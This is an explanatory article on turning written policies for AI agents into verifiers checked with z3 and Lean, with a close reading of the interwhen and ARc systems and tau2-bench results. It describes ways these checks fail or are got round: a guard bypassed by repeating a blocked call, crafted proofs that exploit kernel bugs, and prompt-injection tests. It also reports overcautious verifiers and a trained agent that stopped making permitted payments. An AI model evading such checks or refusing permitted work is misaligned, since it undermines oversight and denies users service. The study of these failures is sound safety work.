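# Generating code-based verifiers from written policies, with formal checks in Lean and z3

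## How a written rule becomes a program that checks it

Organisations that deploy AI systems usually write a policy, a document that sets out in ordinary language what those systems may, must and must not do. Each requirement in the policy is a rule. A language model working as a customer-service agent reads the policy as part of its instructions and then acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs that look up an order, change a flight or issue a refund. Nothing forces the model to follow the policy. One remedy is a verifier, a program that takes the facts of a case and returns whether a rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. Programmers can write verifiers by hand, but this is slow for a long policy. Language models can now write them from the policy text, but it is hard to know whether the resulting program enforces what the policy means.

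An airline's policy might contain this rule: "A customer may cancel within 24 hours of purchase; after that, only business-class bookings may be cancelled." The rule condenses a longer clause from the policy that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated airline agent. A clerk would apply it without much thought, but a programmer must first decide whether exactly 24 hours counts as "within", and whether the 24 hours start when the customer pays or when the airline confirms.

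People wrote rules as programs long before language models could. In Catala, a programming language for legislation that researchers in France presented in 2021, people translate the statute themselves and place each passage beside the code that implements it. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by a language model. It took hold in mathematics, where *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues as the reference point. In 2023 several groups used language models to translate problems into formulas and logic solvers to do the reasoning. One system, Logic-LM, also passed the solver's error messages back to the model so it could revise its translation. Work on company policies divides the task in the same way, but starts from texts that nobody wrote with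 logic in mind.

### One rule in three notations

The cancellation rule takes a few lines of Python. Its inputs are the number of whole hours since purchase and a yes-or-no value for business class, and either may be missing.

```python
def check_cancel(hours, business):
    if business is True or (hours is not None and hours <= 24):
        return "satisfied"
    if hours is None or business is None:
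        return "undecided"
    return "violated"
```

A business-class booking passes even if the purchase time is unknown, because the rule allows it whenever it was bought. A booking 30 hours old with no cabin on record is undecided. The programmer has read "within 24 hours" as "at most 24 hours" and so used `<=`.

The same rule can also become a formula for an SMT solver. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories": the solver decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, where the formulas may concern numbers and other data as well as plain true-or-false values. A widely used solver is z3, created by Leonardo de Moura. In its input language the rule reads:

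```
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const business Bool)
(define-fun may-cancel () Bool
  (or (<= hours 24) business))
```

Microsoft's z3 guide, *Basic Commands*, lists three possible results of a query. `sat` means some assignment of values makes every asserted formula true, `unsat` means no assignment does, and `unknown` means z3 could not determine whether one exists. After a `sat` result, a further command retrieves such an assignment, called a model.

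The verifier runs two z3 queries on the formula. The first asserts the facts of the case together with the rule. If z3 returns `unsat`, the facts and the rule cannot both hold, so the case violates the rule. The second asserts the facts together with the negation of the rule, and here `unsat` means that the case satisfies the rule. If both queries return `sat`, the known facts are not enough to decide whether the case complies. z3 can also return `unknown`, which means only that the solver could not resolve the query and gives no information about the case.

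A solver can also compare two readings of a sentence. To find out whether "at most 24" and "less than 24" differ, one asserts that they disagree and lets z3 search for a case:

```
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const business Bool)
(define-fun at-most () Bool (or (<= hours 24) business))
(define-fun less-than () Bool (or (< hours 24) business))
(assert (not (= at-most less-than)))
(check-sat)
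(get-model)
```

z3 returns `sat`, with the model hours = 24 and business = false. Only one of the two readings lets an economy customer cancel exactly 24 hours after purchase, and the readings agree in every other case. If z3 had returned `unsat`, they would have been equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues ran this kind of test on formal versions of 227 rules from two Texas statutes, and every query finished in under a second.

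The type of a variable matters as much as the comparison sign. "At most 24" and "less than 25" are equivalent for whole numbers, but for real numbers z3 returns `sat` when checking whether they can differ, because 24.5 satisfies only the second. The solver finds such differences reliably for a rule this simple, but the airline has to say which reading it intended.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. A programmer can write a function in it, state a mathematical claim about that function, and supply a proof that a small program called the kernel checks step by step. For the cancellation rule the file has three parts:

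```lean
def MayCancel (hours : Nat) (business : Bool) : Prop :=
  hours ≤ 24 ∨ (24 < hours ∧ business = true)

def check (hours : Nat) (business : Bool) : Bool :=
  decide (hours ≤ 24) || business

theorem check_correct (hours : Nat) (business : Bool) :
    check hours business = true ↔ MayCancel hours business := by
  cases business <;> simp [check, MayCancel] <;> omega
```

`MayCancel` is the formal specification, a statement of the rule in mathematical language. It follows the rule's wording closely, allowing cancellation within 24 hours, or after 24 hours in business class. `check` is the code that would run, and it drops the redundant "after 24 hours". The theorem states that `check` returns true exactly when `MayCancel` holds, for every number of hours and both values of `business`. That covers infinitely many inputs, more than a test suite could try. The last line is the proof, which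 splits the claim into business-class and economy cases, simplifies each, and leaves any remaining arithmetic to a built-in procedure.

If someone replaces every 24 with 42 in both the specification and the function, the same proof still works unchanged because the code still agrees with the specification. Both now allow an economy customer to cancel after 30 hours, which the airline forbids. If someone changes only the function, the proof fails because `check` returns true at 30 hours in economy while `MayCancel` is false. The theorem therefore guards against any mismatch between the specification and the code, but not between the policy and the specification. Lean's reference manual similarly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

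### What has to be trusted in z3 and in Lean

z3 is a large program with many specialised procedures, and bugs in them can make its results wrong, though this is rare in ordinary use. *Once4All* (2025), which used language models to generate test inputs for solvers, found four bugs in z3 and the rival solver cvc5 that produce wrong answers. Three of the z3 bugs it found, counting all kinds, had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) reported that z3's default procedure for finite sets returns `unsat` for a satisfiable formula. The formula requires a set B that contains 0, draws its members from {0, 1, 2, 3} and has a union with itself of size four, which B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies. The bug was still present in a build that included recent fixes to that part of z3.

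A false `unsat` is the dangerous error for policy work. It means that two different readings of a rule are certified as equivalent, or that a search for violations reports none when some exist. The practical risk is small for the cancellation rule, which needs only a comparison of whole numbers and a yes-or-no value, neither of which is close to the reported faults. The risk grows as policies require lists, sets and text.

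Some solvers can output a proof of an `unsat` result for a separate program to check. This helps, but the proof may be for the wrong problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a new solver, Sundance, that ignored the commands that open and close temporary assumptions. It could therefore return `unsat` for a script whose only contradiction came from an assumption the script had already withdrawn, along with a proof of the problem it had wrongly assembled.

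Lean users have to trust less code. They can use any tools to search for a proof, including a language model, because the proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. June 2026 slides from the Lean project list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A disagreement between these kernels exposes a bug that running only one would not reveal.

A small kernel doesn't help if the proof rests on an unproved assumption. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The Lean documentation warns that the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything, so anyone who receives a generated proof needs to reject it if it uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and for an ordinary finished proof the list should contain nothing other than the three standard axioms.

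The manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, along with deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends a more careful check for them using a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes the theorem statements in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its statements match the trusted ones, and in its strictest mode runs the proof through several kernels.

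Two kernel bugs in July 2026 tested that design. Lean's release notes of 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, helped by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a way to make the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood, though this did not work against comparator. Six days later Lean fixed a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did get past comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have that bug, but Kumar showed that one crafted proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Each attack needed a program built to exploit the kernel, and a proof about cancellations written in good faith would not have triggered either bug.

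Even a perfect kernel certifies only the function as Lean's logic defines it. The machine runs a compiled version, so the compiler must also be trusted, along with whatever program supplies the inputs.

### Where error enters

Four steps connect the airline's policy document to a cancelled booking: translating the policy into a formal rule, translating the rule into code, turning the facts of the case into input values, and acting on the verdict. A verifier can fail at any one of these steps even if the other three are correct.

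A formal rule is faithful if it means the same thing as the policy sentence, and the 42-hour specification is not faithful. Coverage is the share of a policy's rules that some verifier encodes. The fuller airline policy in τ²-bench shows how faithfulness and coverage differ. It allows cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason. A separate rule bars the agent from cancelling once the customer has flown any part of the trip. Suppose the short rule in the Lean file were used as the formal version of the cancellation clause. A customer whose flight the airline cancelled three days after purchase would get a false refusal, a verdict that blocks something the policy allows, because the formal rule omits two of the four grounds. A business-class customer who had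 already flown the outbound leg would get a false approval, a verdict that passes something the policy forbids, because no verifier encodes the separate rule.

Solvers and proof checkers cannot show that the formal rule matches the written policy, because they don't take the policy as input. Checking the match requires other evidence, such as human review or translating the rule back into ordinary language and comparing it with the policy. Amrollahi and colleagues caution that this round trip can settle on a reading that is consistent but wrong.

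Of the steps from written rule to program, only the step from formal rule to code can be proved correct. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the specification, the verifier and the proof together, so people only have to review the specification. Without a proof, people have to check that the code follows the formal rule by testing and reading it.

State extraction means getting the input values from a conversation, a reasoning trace, a tool call or a database. The cancellation check needs a number of hours, which another program must compute from the time on the reservation and the current time. If that program rounds 24 hours and 40 minutes down to 24, the verifier approves a late cancellation. The same happens if a time-zone error makes a booking from 25 hours ago appear to be 24 hours old. A proof about `check` doesn't reveal either error, because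 the theorem holds for whatever number `check` receives.

Bhat and colleagues found errors in only 0.04% of the states they extracted from maze puzzles and in none of about 14,600 tool calls. These figures are encouraging, but tool calls have labelled arguments that a simple parser can read. It takes more interpretation to determine whether a customer has agreed to a charge or given a reason that the insurance covers.

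Finally, enforcement depends on what the surrounding software does with the verifier's verdict. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes an advisory arrangement that removes the first unauthorised attempt to change the database and sends the agent guidance on the step it missed. The check then stays off until the customer's next message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. This may be a reasonable trade-off to keep conversations moving, but it is a weaker guarantee than a check that no call can bypass.

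Undecided verdicts require a similar choice. Bhat and colleagues define a trace as compliant as long as no rule comes out false, so an unknown value is not a violation. For an irreversible refund, an operator might well prefer to treat unknown values as violations, even though this would wrongly refuse more refunds.

The literature often discusses these errors in terms of "soundness", but the word has several meanings. A soundness bug in a solver is a wrong `sat` or `unsat` result, while in Lean it is a flaw that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Bhat and colleagues call a verifier sound if its output matches the rule on all inputs, and they also call their whole system sound because it returns only answers that pass the verifiers. The system could be sound in the second sense even if its verifiers enforced the wrong rules. They also use "completeness" in two senses, first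 to mean that every rule is encoded in some verifier and later that the verifiers catch every violation. "False approval" and "false refusal" are safer terms because both compare the verdict with the policy.

### Three uses of a verdict

The most direct use of a verifier is as a gate, which sits in front of a tool and blocks any call that fails the check. If the economy customer at 30 hours had persuaded the agent to cancel, the gate would still have stopped the cancellation. Blocking puts a firm limit on damage, but every false refusal immediately denies service to a legitimate customer.

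A verdict can also serve as feedback. The verifier returns the violation with a short explanation, for instance that the booking is 30 hours old and in economy, and the model uses it to correct its reasoning or explain the refusal. The interwhen system uses feedback but returns no solution after five failed corrections. Feedback works only if the model responds to it, so designers often also block actions that would change records if they fail the check.

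The third use is to reward a model in training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a gate compiled from written security policies to grade an agent's own past runs. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in tool results can hijack an agent. The good examples were runs that completed the task without a forbidden call, and the bad examples were runs cut off just after a forbidden call. Training made the good examples more probable relative to the bad. On tasks held out from training, with the gate switched off, the share of runs containing a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. A comparison model, whose bad examples were failed runs without violations, still had violations in 31.9% of runs, so most of the improvement came from the gate's grading rather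 than from training alone.

A faulty verifier does more harm in training than at run time. The model learns habits from the verifier's occasional errors and keeps them after the verifier is removed. Training also rewards the model for finding errors that would seldom come up in ordinary use. Yu's agent shows the first effect. The gate had refused the only successful payments in the training runs, although the tasks called for them, and on held-out tasks the trained agent's permitted payments dropped from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. False refusals cannot explain all of the avoidance, because the agent also stopped creating calendar events in travel tasks, despite 25 legitimate examples in the collected runs.

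Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observed the second effect in *PROBE*, where they trained a model to provoke policy violations in another agent and used a language model to judge some of the rules. Under one training method, the number of violations the judge reported for a rule requiring explicit confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them.

### τ²-bench, the common test

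Much of the evidence on generated verifiers comes from τ²-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service. The version Barres and colleagues published in June 2025 has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In each domain, the agent receives a policy document, a database and tools that read or change records. The airline policy includes a warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through unless the agent or a gate blocks it.

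A second language model plays the customer. It works from a script that gives the reason for the call, what the customer knows and what the customer will accept, and it reveals these details gradually. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a mock phone, and the agent must talk the customer through using them. Annotators who reviewed sample conversations found that errors by the simulated customer made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom.

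The benchmark scores agents mostly on results. Depending on the task, it compares the final database with the expected one, tests final conditions such as whether the phone has service, checks that the agent conveyed required information, or looks for expected actions in the record. For telecom tasks, it only tests final conditions. Papers often report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts, which penalises agents that succeed only some of the time.

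A passing score is therefore weak evidence of compliance. An agent that skips a required check but happens to reach the right final state still passes. Yu reports that 17 of 98 passing airline runs by an unguarded model broke a rule that the verifiers encoded. A compliant run can also fail. The telecom policy caps a data top-up at 2 GB, but Bhat and colleagues found that success required exactly 2 GB, so a verifier that follows the policy would approve a smaller top-up that the benchmark marks as a failure.

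Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released on 18 March 2026, added tests of banking support and live voice calls. It also corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, so scores on the corrected tasks are not directly comparable with scores on the originals.

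## interwhen and verifiers proved correct in Lean

Microsoft Research's open-source library interwhen turns a written policy into verifiers and runs them while a language model works. It produces the verifiers in an offline phase, once per policy, and applies them in an online phase during every task. The verifiers can be ordinary Python functions or Lean functions that come with a proof. Bhat and colleagues tried both kinds on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and measured separately how much of the agent's improvement came from the policy document.

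### From policy to verifiers

In the offline phase, a frontier model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) receives the policy as a text file, a description of the task or workflow, and optionally a list of the agent's tools. It returns a verifier for each rule and a map of which verifiers run at which point.

The τ²-bench retail policy allows a cancelled order to be refunded only to its payment source. The model writes a function for this rule, `check_refund_mode`, which takes the order number, the customer's payment method and the proposed refund destination. The map links the function to the `cancel_order` tool, so the software runs the check just before that tool would run. If the destination differs from the payment source, the function returns a short explanation that the agent can act on.

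The map matters as much as the function, because if the agent can also issue refunds through a second tool that the map omits, even a correct refund check won't run on those refunds.

For telecom, the prompt specifies a single Python module with a separate function for each concrete rule in the policy and in a second document that sets out the troubleshooting workflow. Each function returns valid or invalid, along with a reason. There is no third value for undecided cases, so either the generated code or the software around it must handle missing facts. Generating the telecom verifiers took about 35,000 tokens and cost roughly $2, after which the agent runs without the frontier model.

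### Checking a run in progress

During a task, the software first obtains the verifier's inputs. Ordinary code reads the order number and refund destination from the tool call. Details that only the customer supplies, such as a phone number or travel status, may not appear in the call, so a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, extracts them from the customer's message.

Puzzles have no tool calls to read, so the software periodically copies the reasoning so far into a side branch and adds a prompt that makes the model write down its current state in a fixed format. The main reasoning continues in the meantime. For a maze, the format lists each move with its coordinates and a running count of turns.

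Verifiers run in parallel with the model, so a correct run loses little time. When a verifier finds a violation, the system stops the model, discards everything after the faulty step, appends the feedback and lets the model continue. If the corrections keep failing, the system returns no answer.

Checking a refund in parallel would be dangerous because the money could be sent before the check finished. Lara and Sharma, in *Introducing Interwhen*, therefore describe parallel checking as a method for reversible tool calls. In the cancellation example, the check runs before the tool does, so it can block the call.

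Bhat and colleagues also tested whether the feedback itself helps. They replayed saved reasoning traces with and without the feedback messages and measured the probability the model gave the correct answer out of four. The messages raised this probability by 33 percentage points on average on mazes, and by 8 on a set of map puzzles. The first message in a maze trace produced most of the gain, raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Later messages added less because the model usually favoured the right answer by then.

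### Specification, verifier and proof

In the Lean version, the frontier model writes three things for each rule: a formal specification, a function that will do the checking, and a proof that the two agree. The paper's worked example is another retail rule, under which a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. With shorter names, and with the list of refund types written out, it looks like this:

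```lean
inductive Refund where
  | original | giftCard | other

def Allowed (r : Refund) : Prop :=
  r = .original ∨ r = .giftCard

def check : Refund → Bool
  | .original | .giftCard => true
  | .other => false

theorem check_iff (r : Refund) : check r = true ↔ Allowed r := by
  cases r <;> simp [check, Allowed]
```

`Refund` lists three kinds of destination, and the specification, `Allowed`, permits the first two. `check` is the function that runs. According to the theorem, `check` returns true for exactly the destinations that `Allowed` permits. The proof handles the three kinds one at a time, and the system accepts the function only if Lean accepts the proof.

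When Lean rejects an attempt, the software prompts the model again, until Lean accepts the specification, function and proof together. A rejection does not show which of the three is wrong. If the model had written `check` so that it refused gift cards, the proof would fail at the gift-card case, and the model could repair it either by correcting `check` or by deleting gift cards from `Allowed`. Lean would accept both repairs, although the second changes the rule. Whoever reviews the specification therefore has to read the version left after the last repair.

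The design leaves only that review to people. A person compares each policy sentence with its specification to find differences in meaning, and also looks for rules that conflict or cannot be satisfied. Bhat and colleagues did this for all 20 rules in the telecom policy and found no mismatches. The result is encouraging, but it covers one short policy, and reading one rule at a time is a poor way to find structural defects such as contradictions between rules.

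The refund example is too simple to show the value of a proof. `check` has only three possible inputs, so testing all three would establish as much as the theorem does. The specification is also about as long as the code, so reviewing the specification instead saves almost no work. Proofs are more useful for rules about amounts and times, such as the cancellation rule.

The Lean example also leaves out part of the retail rule, and its proof cannot reveal the omission. Elsewhere in the paper, the rule requires an *existing* gift card, but the Lean version has a single value for all gift cards, so a refund to a newly issued one would satisfy both the specification and the function. Whether the system would approve such a refund depends on code the theorem does not cover, which sorts each payment number into one of the three kinds.

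The proof also doesn't cover the map that attaches verifiers to actions. The policy allows a cancelled order to be refunded to a gift card only if the customer paid with that card. If the map attached the gift-card verifier to `cancel_order`, the agent could issue refunds that the policy forbids, and the proof would still be valid. Ruling out such errors requires a proof about the engine that runs the verifiers, in addition to proofs about individual verifiers.

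Until recently, few organisations would have paid for a formal proof about a refund policy. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that cheaper proofs would let people verify much more software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

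A badly stated theorem is still a risk. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which the proofs took one to two times as long as writing the accompanying paper. A mistake in the part that people had to take on trust weakened one of the theorems, and the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to audit the work. When proofs take less effort, more of the work therefore shifts to reviewing specifications.

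### What z3 checks

Lean checks that the verifier is correct before any task begins. In the interwhen experiments, z3 instead checks the model's reasoning in two kinds of puzzle while the model is still working.

SpatialMap puzzles give the directions between some places, and the model must infer others. The software gives z3 the stated relations as constraints. When the model outputs a relation, such as the museum being north-west of the park, z3 checks whether it is consistent with those constraints. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model must work out which features belong to which house. The software reads the model's partial assignment and uses z3 to check whether it contradicts the clues.

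All these constraints come from the puzzle, not a policy document. An appendix names z3 as an alternative to Lean for proving that a verifier matches its specification, but the worked example and the telecom comparison both use Lean.

A test for contradictions rejects impossible claims but accepts unsupported ones. This doesn't matter in ZebraLogic, where each puzzle has exactly one solution, so any assignment that fits all the clues is part of it. But a map description may not determine the direction between two places, and z3 then accepts several different answers as consistent with it.

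The results fit this difference. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, improved from 74.7% to 84.7% on SpatialMap with z3 feedback, and from 79.2% to at least 90.6% on the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. When the system could also restart after a failed final check, its score rose to 99.5% on the large ZebraLogic puzzles but only to 85.3% on SpatialMap.

The timing of the check also matters. In a comparison run, the same verifiers checked only finished answers, with up to four attempts per puzzle. SpatialMap accuracy stayed at 74.8% and the model used almost no extra tokens, so the verifiers must rarely have rejected an answer. Most of the errors z3 caught were in the intermediate claims.

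Lean has a second, weaker role in these experiments. On Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the verifier is the Lean compiler, and its error messages serve as feedback. Accuracy on code generation rose from 56.1% to 71.6%. Code that compiles can still produce wrong results, so this check is much less demanding than the proof in the refund example.

### Where the telecom gain comes from

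The main telecom experiment uses what the benchmark calls solo mode. The agent has all the tools and receives the customer's information at the start, with no simulated customer to talk to. Bhat and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on 114 tasks with different sets of verifiers:

| Verifiers | Score | Tokens, relative to no verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.17% | 100% |
| Derived from the policy | 42.11% | 117% |
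| Policy, plus rules mined from traces | 71.10% | 97% |
| Policy and traces, plus checks derived from the prompt | 87.70% | 97% |
| The full set, with policy verifiers in Lean | 83.77% | 112% |
| Checks derived from the prompt, alone | 38.67% | 112% |

The policy-derived verifiers contribute only 9.9 of the 55.5 points that the full set adds. Mined rules contribute 29.0 and prompt-derived checks contribute 16.6.

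The researchers mined rules from traces by running the unaided model on ten development tasks and looking for requirements that the benchmark enforced but the policy omitted or stated differently. One was the data top-up of exactly 2 GB. They added these requirements to the policy text and regenerated the verifiers, without editing any code by hand.

Adding "exactly 2 GB" makes the verifier match the benchmark but depart from the written policy, so it would now falsely refuse a customer who wanted 1 GB. A company might find it useful to learn that its staff follow a stricter rule than the one in its handbook, but someone would then have to decide which rule is right. The experiment used the benchmark's grader as the standard, so part of the 29-point gain measures agreement with the grader rather than compliance with the policy.

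Bhat and colleagues state that the ten development tasks came from a training split and that they scored the system on separate tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their scoring 114 tasks, because the telecom domain has only 114. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, lists 74 training and 40 test tasks for retail, which are all 114 tasks in that domain. If the telecom tasks are split the same way, the ten were among those scored. They could instead have come from outside the standard set, since the benchmark has an automatic task generator.

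Overlap alone could not explain the gain. Ten tasks are 8.8% of 114, so even if all ten went from failure to success, they would account for less than a third of the 29 points. The similarity between tasks is a more important reason for caution. Barres and colleagues explain that the generator builds its tasks from a small set of reusable blocks, so a rule learnt from one failure is likely to apply to many other tasks, even if no task appears in both sets. An operator with more varied requests would probably gain less from ten traces.

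The prompt-derived check is based on the customer's request, not the policy. A small language model reads the request and lists the actions it calls for, and the software checks that the agent has carried them out before the interaction ends. This helps the agent finish the job even when stopping halfway would break no policy rule. The model writes a new list for each task, so no person reviews it in advance and no proof covers it.

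The policy document matters more when the agent has to deal with a simulated customer, as the telecom tasks were meant to test. There, Qwen3-30B scored 24.56% without verifiers, 41.20% with policy-derived verifiers and 55.26% with the full set, so more than half of the improvement came from the policy. The paper's headline result, an increase from 32% to 87%, comes from solo mode.

The Lean version scored 3.9 points below the Python version, a difference of four or five tasks. People had validated the Python verifiers by hand, so the result suggests that the automatic loop of specification, function and proof can replace much of that work. There is no evidence here that proofs improve the agent's performance, and little reason to expect them to if the Python code was already correct.

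One table labels the scores pass^4, but another reports the same numbers as averages over four runs, which is a more lenient measure. The Lean score corresponds to 95.5 of 114 tasks, which is possible only if it is an average.

The same verifiers also helped other models. In solo mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 20.2% to 65.8% and GPT-5.4 mini from 47.4% to 82.5%. With a simulated customer, both started at 18.4%, and Haiku reached only 32.5% and GPT-5.4 mini 34.2%. Stronger models have hardly any room to improve on these tasks, since LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. In terms of task scores, the method's practical appeal is that a small, cheap model can do work that would otherwise need a large one.

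Gains were smaller on VitaBench, a travel-booking benchmark that has no policy document. For this benchmark, a language model extracts constraints such as budget and dates from the customer's request, and a language model also judges whether a booking violates them. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 17.0% to 23.0% and GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 57.7%.

### Vague policies and blocked tools

The telecom policy contains rules that a program can test, such as a cap on data. AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, has only a list of ways agents fail. One entry is calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, but it does not define what information is necessary.

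For this benchmark, the frontier model fills in lists that a fixed verifier applies, rather than writing a new function for each rule. There are three kinds of list: tools to block, tools that must run before others, and tools whose results need checking. The model draws up the lists once for each environment in one variant, and for each task in the other, where it also sees the customer's request.

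The lists for each environment raised the safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%, and the lists for each task raised it to 72.31%. On tasks that an agent could complete safely, the helpfulness score fell from 98.24% to 95.38% with the environment lists and to 89.26% with the task lists. Bhat and colleagues attribute this drop to the verifiers blocking too many actions when a policy is vague.

The prompts also encouraged blocking. The environment prompt instructs the model to block any tool whose description contains warning signs such as "beta" or "use with caution", and the task prompt describes blocking as the model's primary job. Both prompts also include an instruction not to obstruct legitimate requests, but this did not prevent the loss. When a policy leaves the threshold open, the person who writes the generation prompt sets it. A Lean proof would not help, because it would show only that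 the verifier applies that threshold consistently.

### Errors in the extracted values

Bhat and colleagues compared extracted values with the true ones on held-out runs. Of about 12,000 maze states, 5 were wrong and another 15 were missing. They found no errors in the tool calls or in 398 values that the small model extracted from customers' messages.

The 398 values test interpretation more than the tool calls do, but the sample is small. Even with no errors found, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. The values were also easy to extract, since they were things like account numbers, phone numbers and countries, which customers state outright. Using GPT-5.4 instead of the small model for extraction raised the telecom score only from 87.70% to 87.72%.

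An unknown value does not count as a violation, so the run continues when a value is missing. In the refund example, the payment source comes from the earlier part of the run. If the agent never looked up how the customer paid, that input would be empty and the refund could go through unchecked. Reading the payment method directly from the order database would prevent this.

In the puzzles, the same model does the reasoning and reports its state to the verifier. A correct report therefore shows that the model can describe a valid step when asked, but not necessarily that it relied on that step.

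### When checking helps

If extraction sometimes fails, a verifier will raise some false alarms, and its feedback may cause a compliant run to break a rule. Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model to work out when verification is still worthwhile. At each step, a run is either compliant or non-compliant. Without verifiers, a compliant run breaks a rule at the next step with probability δ, and a non-compliant run recovers with probability γ. Over a long run, the transitions between the two states balance, so the share of compliant steps settles at γ/(γ+δ).

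With interwhen, the probability of staying compliant becomes a₁ and the probability of recovering becomes b₁:

a₁ = β′(1−δ) + (1−β′)φ_safe

b₁ = βφ_fix + (1−β)γ

Here β′ is the probability that the verifier correctly passes a compliant state, and φ_safe is the probability that the run stays compliant after a false alarm. The probability of catching a violation is β, and φ_fix is the probability that the feedback then repairs it. Long-run compliance is now b₁/(b₁+1−a₁). This is at least as high as before exactly when

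γ/δ ≤ b₁/(1−a₁)

The left side is the ratio of the recovery rate to the lapse rate for the unaided agent, and the right side is the same ratio for the agent with verifiers.

A verifier that catches most violations can still lower compliance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent lapses with probability 0.1 and recovers without feedback with probability 0.3. The ratio of recovery to lapse probability is then 3, and long-run compliance is 75%. The verifier catches 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 20% of compliant states. Feedback repairs 40% of the violations caught, and half of the false alarms lead the agent into a violation. Then a₁ is 0.82 and b₁ is 0.39, so the ratio falls to about 2.2 and compliance to 68%. Without the false alarms, compliance would rise to 80%.

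A second theorem, which covers runs of any length, shows that interwhen does not lower the probability of compliance at any step if three conditions hold. The unaided agent must be at least as likely to remain compliant as to recover from a violation, feedback must repair violations at least as often as the agent would by itself, and the verifier must raise no false alarms.

Bhat and colleagues could check compliance with two rules entirely from execution logs. For these rules, they estimated δ = 0.45 and γ = 0, so the unaided agent lapsed often and never recovered. The verifiers made no errors and the feedback always worked, so β, β′ and φ_fix are all 1. That gives a₁ = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and b₁ = 1. The left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The condition formally applies only when γ is above zero, but the paper proves the same conclusion for γ = 0. Long-run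 compliance is 0 without verifiers and 1/1.45, or about 69%, with them.

Measured compliance on these rules rose from 62% to 100%. The paper notes that long-run values need not match the results of short runs, but the model does not reach 100% for short runs either. For a run that starts out compliant, it predicts 55% compliance after one step, 75% after two and 66% after three, before settling near 69%. These predictions are probably too low because the model lets every violation stand for one step before the repair, whereas interwhen can stop a forbidden tool call before it runs.

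In other respects the model is too optimistic. It assumes that detection errors are random and independent, but a verifier built on a misread rule gives the same wrong verdict every time the same situation arises. It omits violations of rules that no verifier encodes. It also assumes that every violation can in principle be repaired, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Because the model tracks only compliance, an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and the helpfulness lost on AgentSafetyBench would not show up in the model's results.

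## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and translation into solver logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) evaluate what a chatbot tells people rather than what an agent does. If an airline's assistant tells a customer she can have a refund, ARc compares the answer with a formal version of the refund policy and reports whether the policy supports it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the service in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its safeguards for language-model output. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how ARc works and how well it performs.

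ARc keeps the rules as formulas that an SMT solver applies directly. It generates no checking code, so there is no program to prove correct against a specification in Lean. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) name z3 as the solver in an earlier version of the paper under the same title. Language models still have to translate the policy once, in advance, and each answer as it arrives, and either translation can be wrong.

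### From document to policy model

The component that translates the policy is called the policy model creator. It first splits the document into short spans, because language models make more mistakes on long inputs full of distracting material. For each span, a model picks out the statements that it can formalise and writes them in SMT-LIB, the language of the z3 examples above. The output consists of types (such as a list of reasons for a flight disruption), variables, and rules that connect the variables. One rule from a park's price list looks like this:

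```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

The arrow means "if … then", so in low season the admission fee is 75% of the base fee. If the model writes a malformed rule, the software returns the error and prompts the model to fix the rule.

Every variable has a plain-language description, which the models later use to match a customer's words to the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If `tenureMonths` is described only as "how long the employee has worked", a model may record "2 years" as 2 instead of 24.

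Different spans may use different variable names for the same thing. To find these duplicates, the software turns each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the variables whose embeddings are closest. It then merges each group into one variable and renames variables that share a name but belong to different groups.

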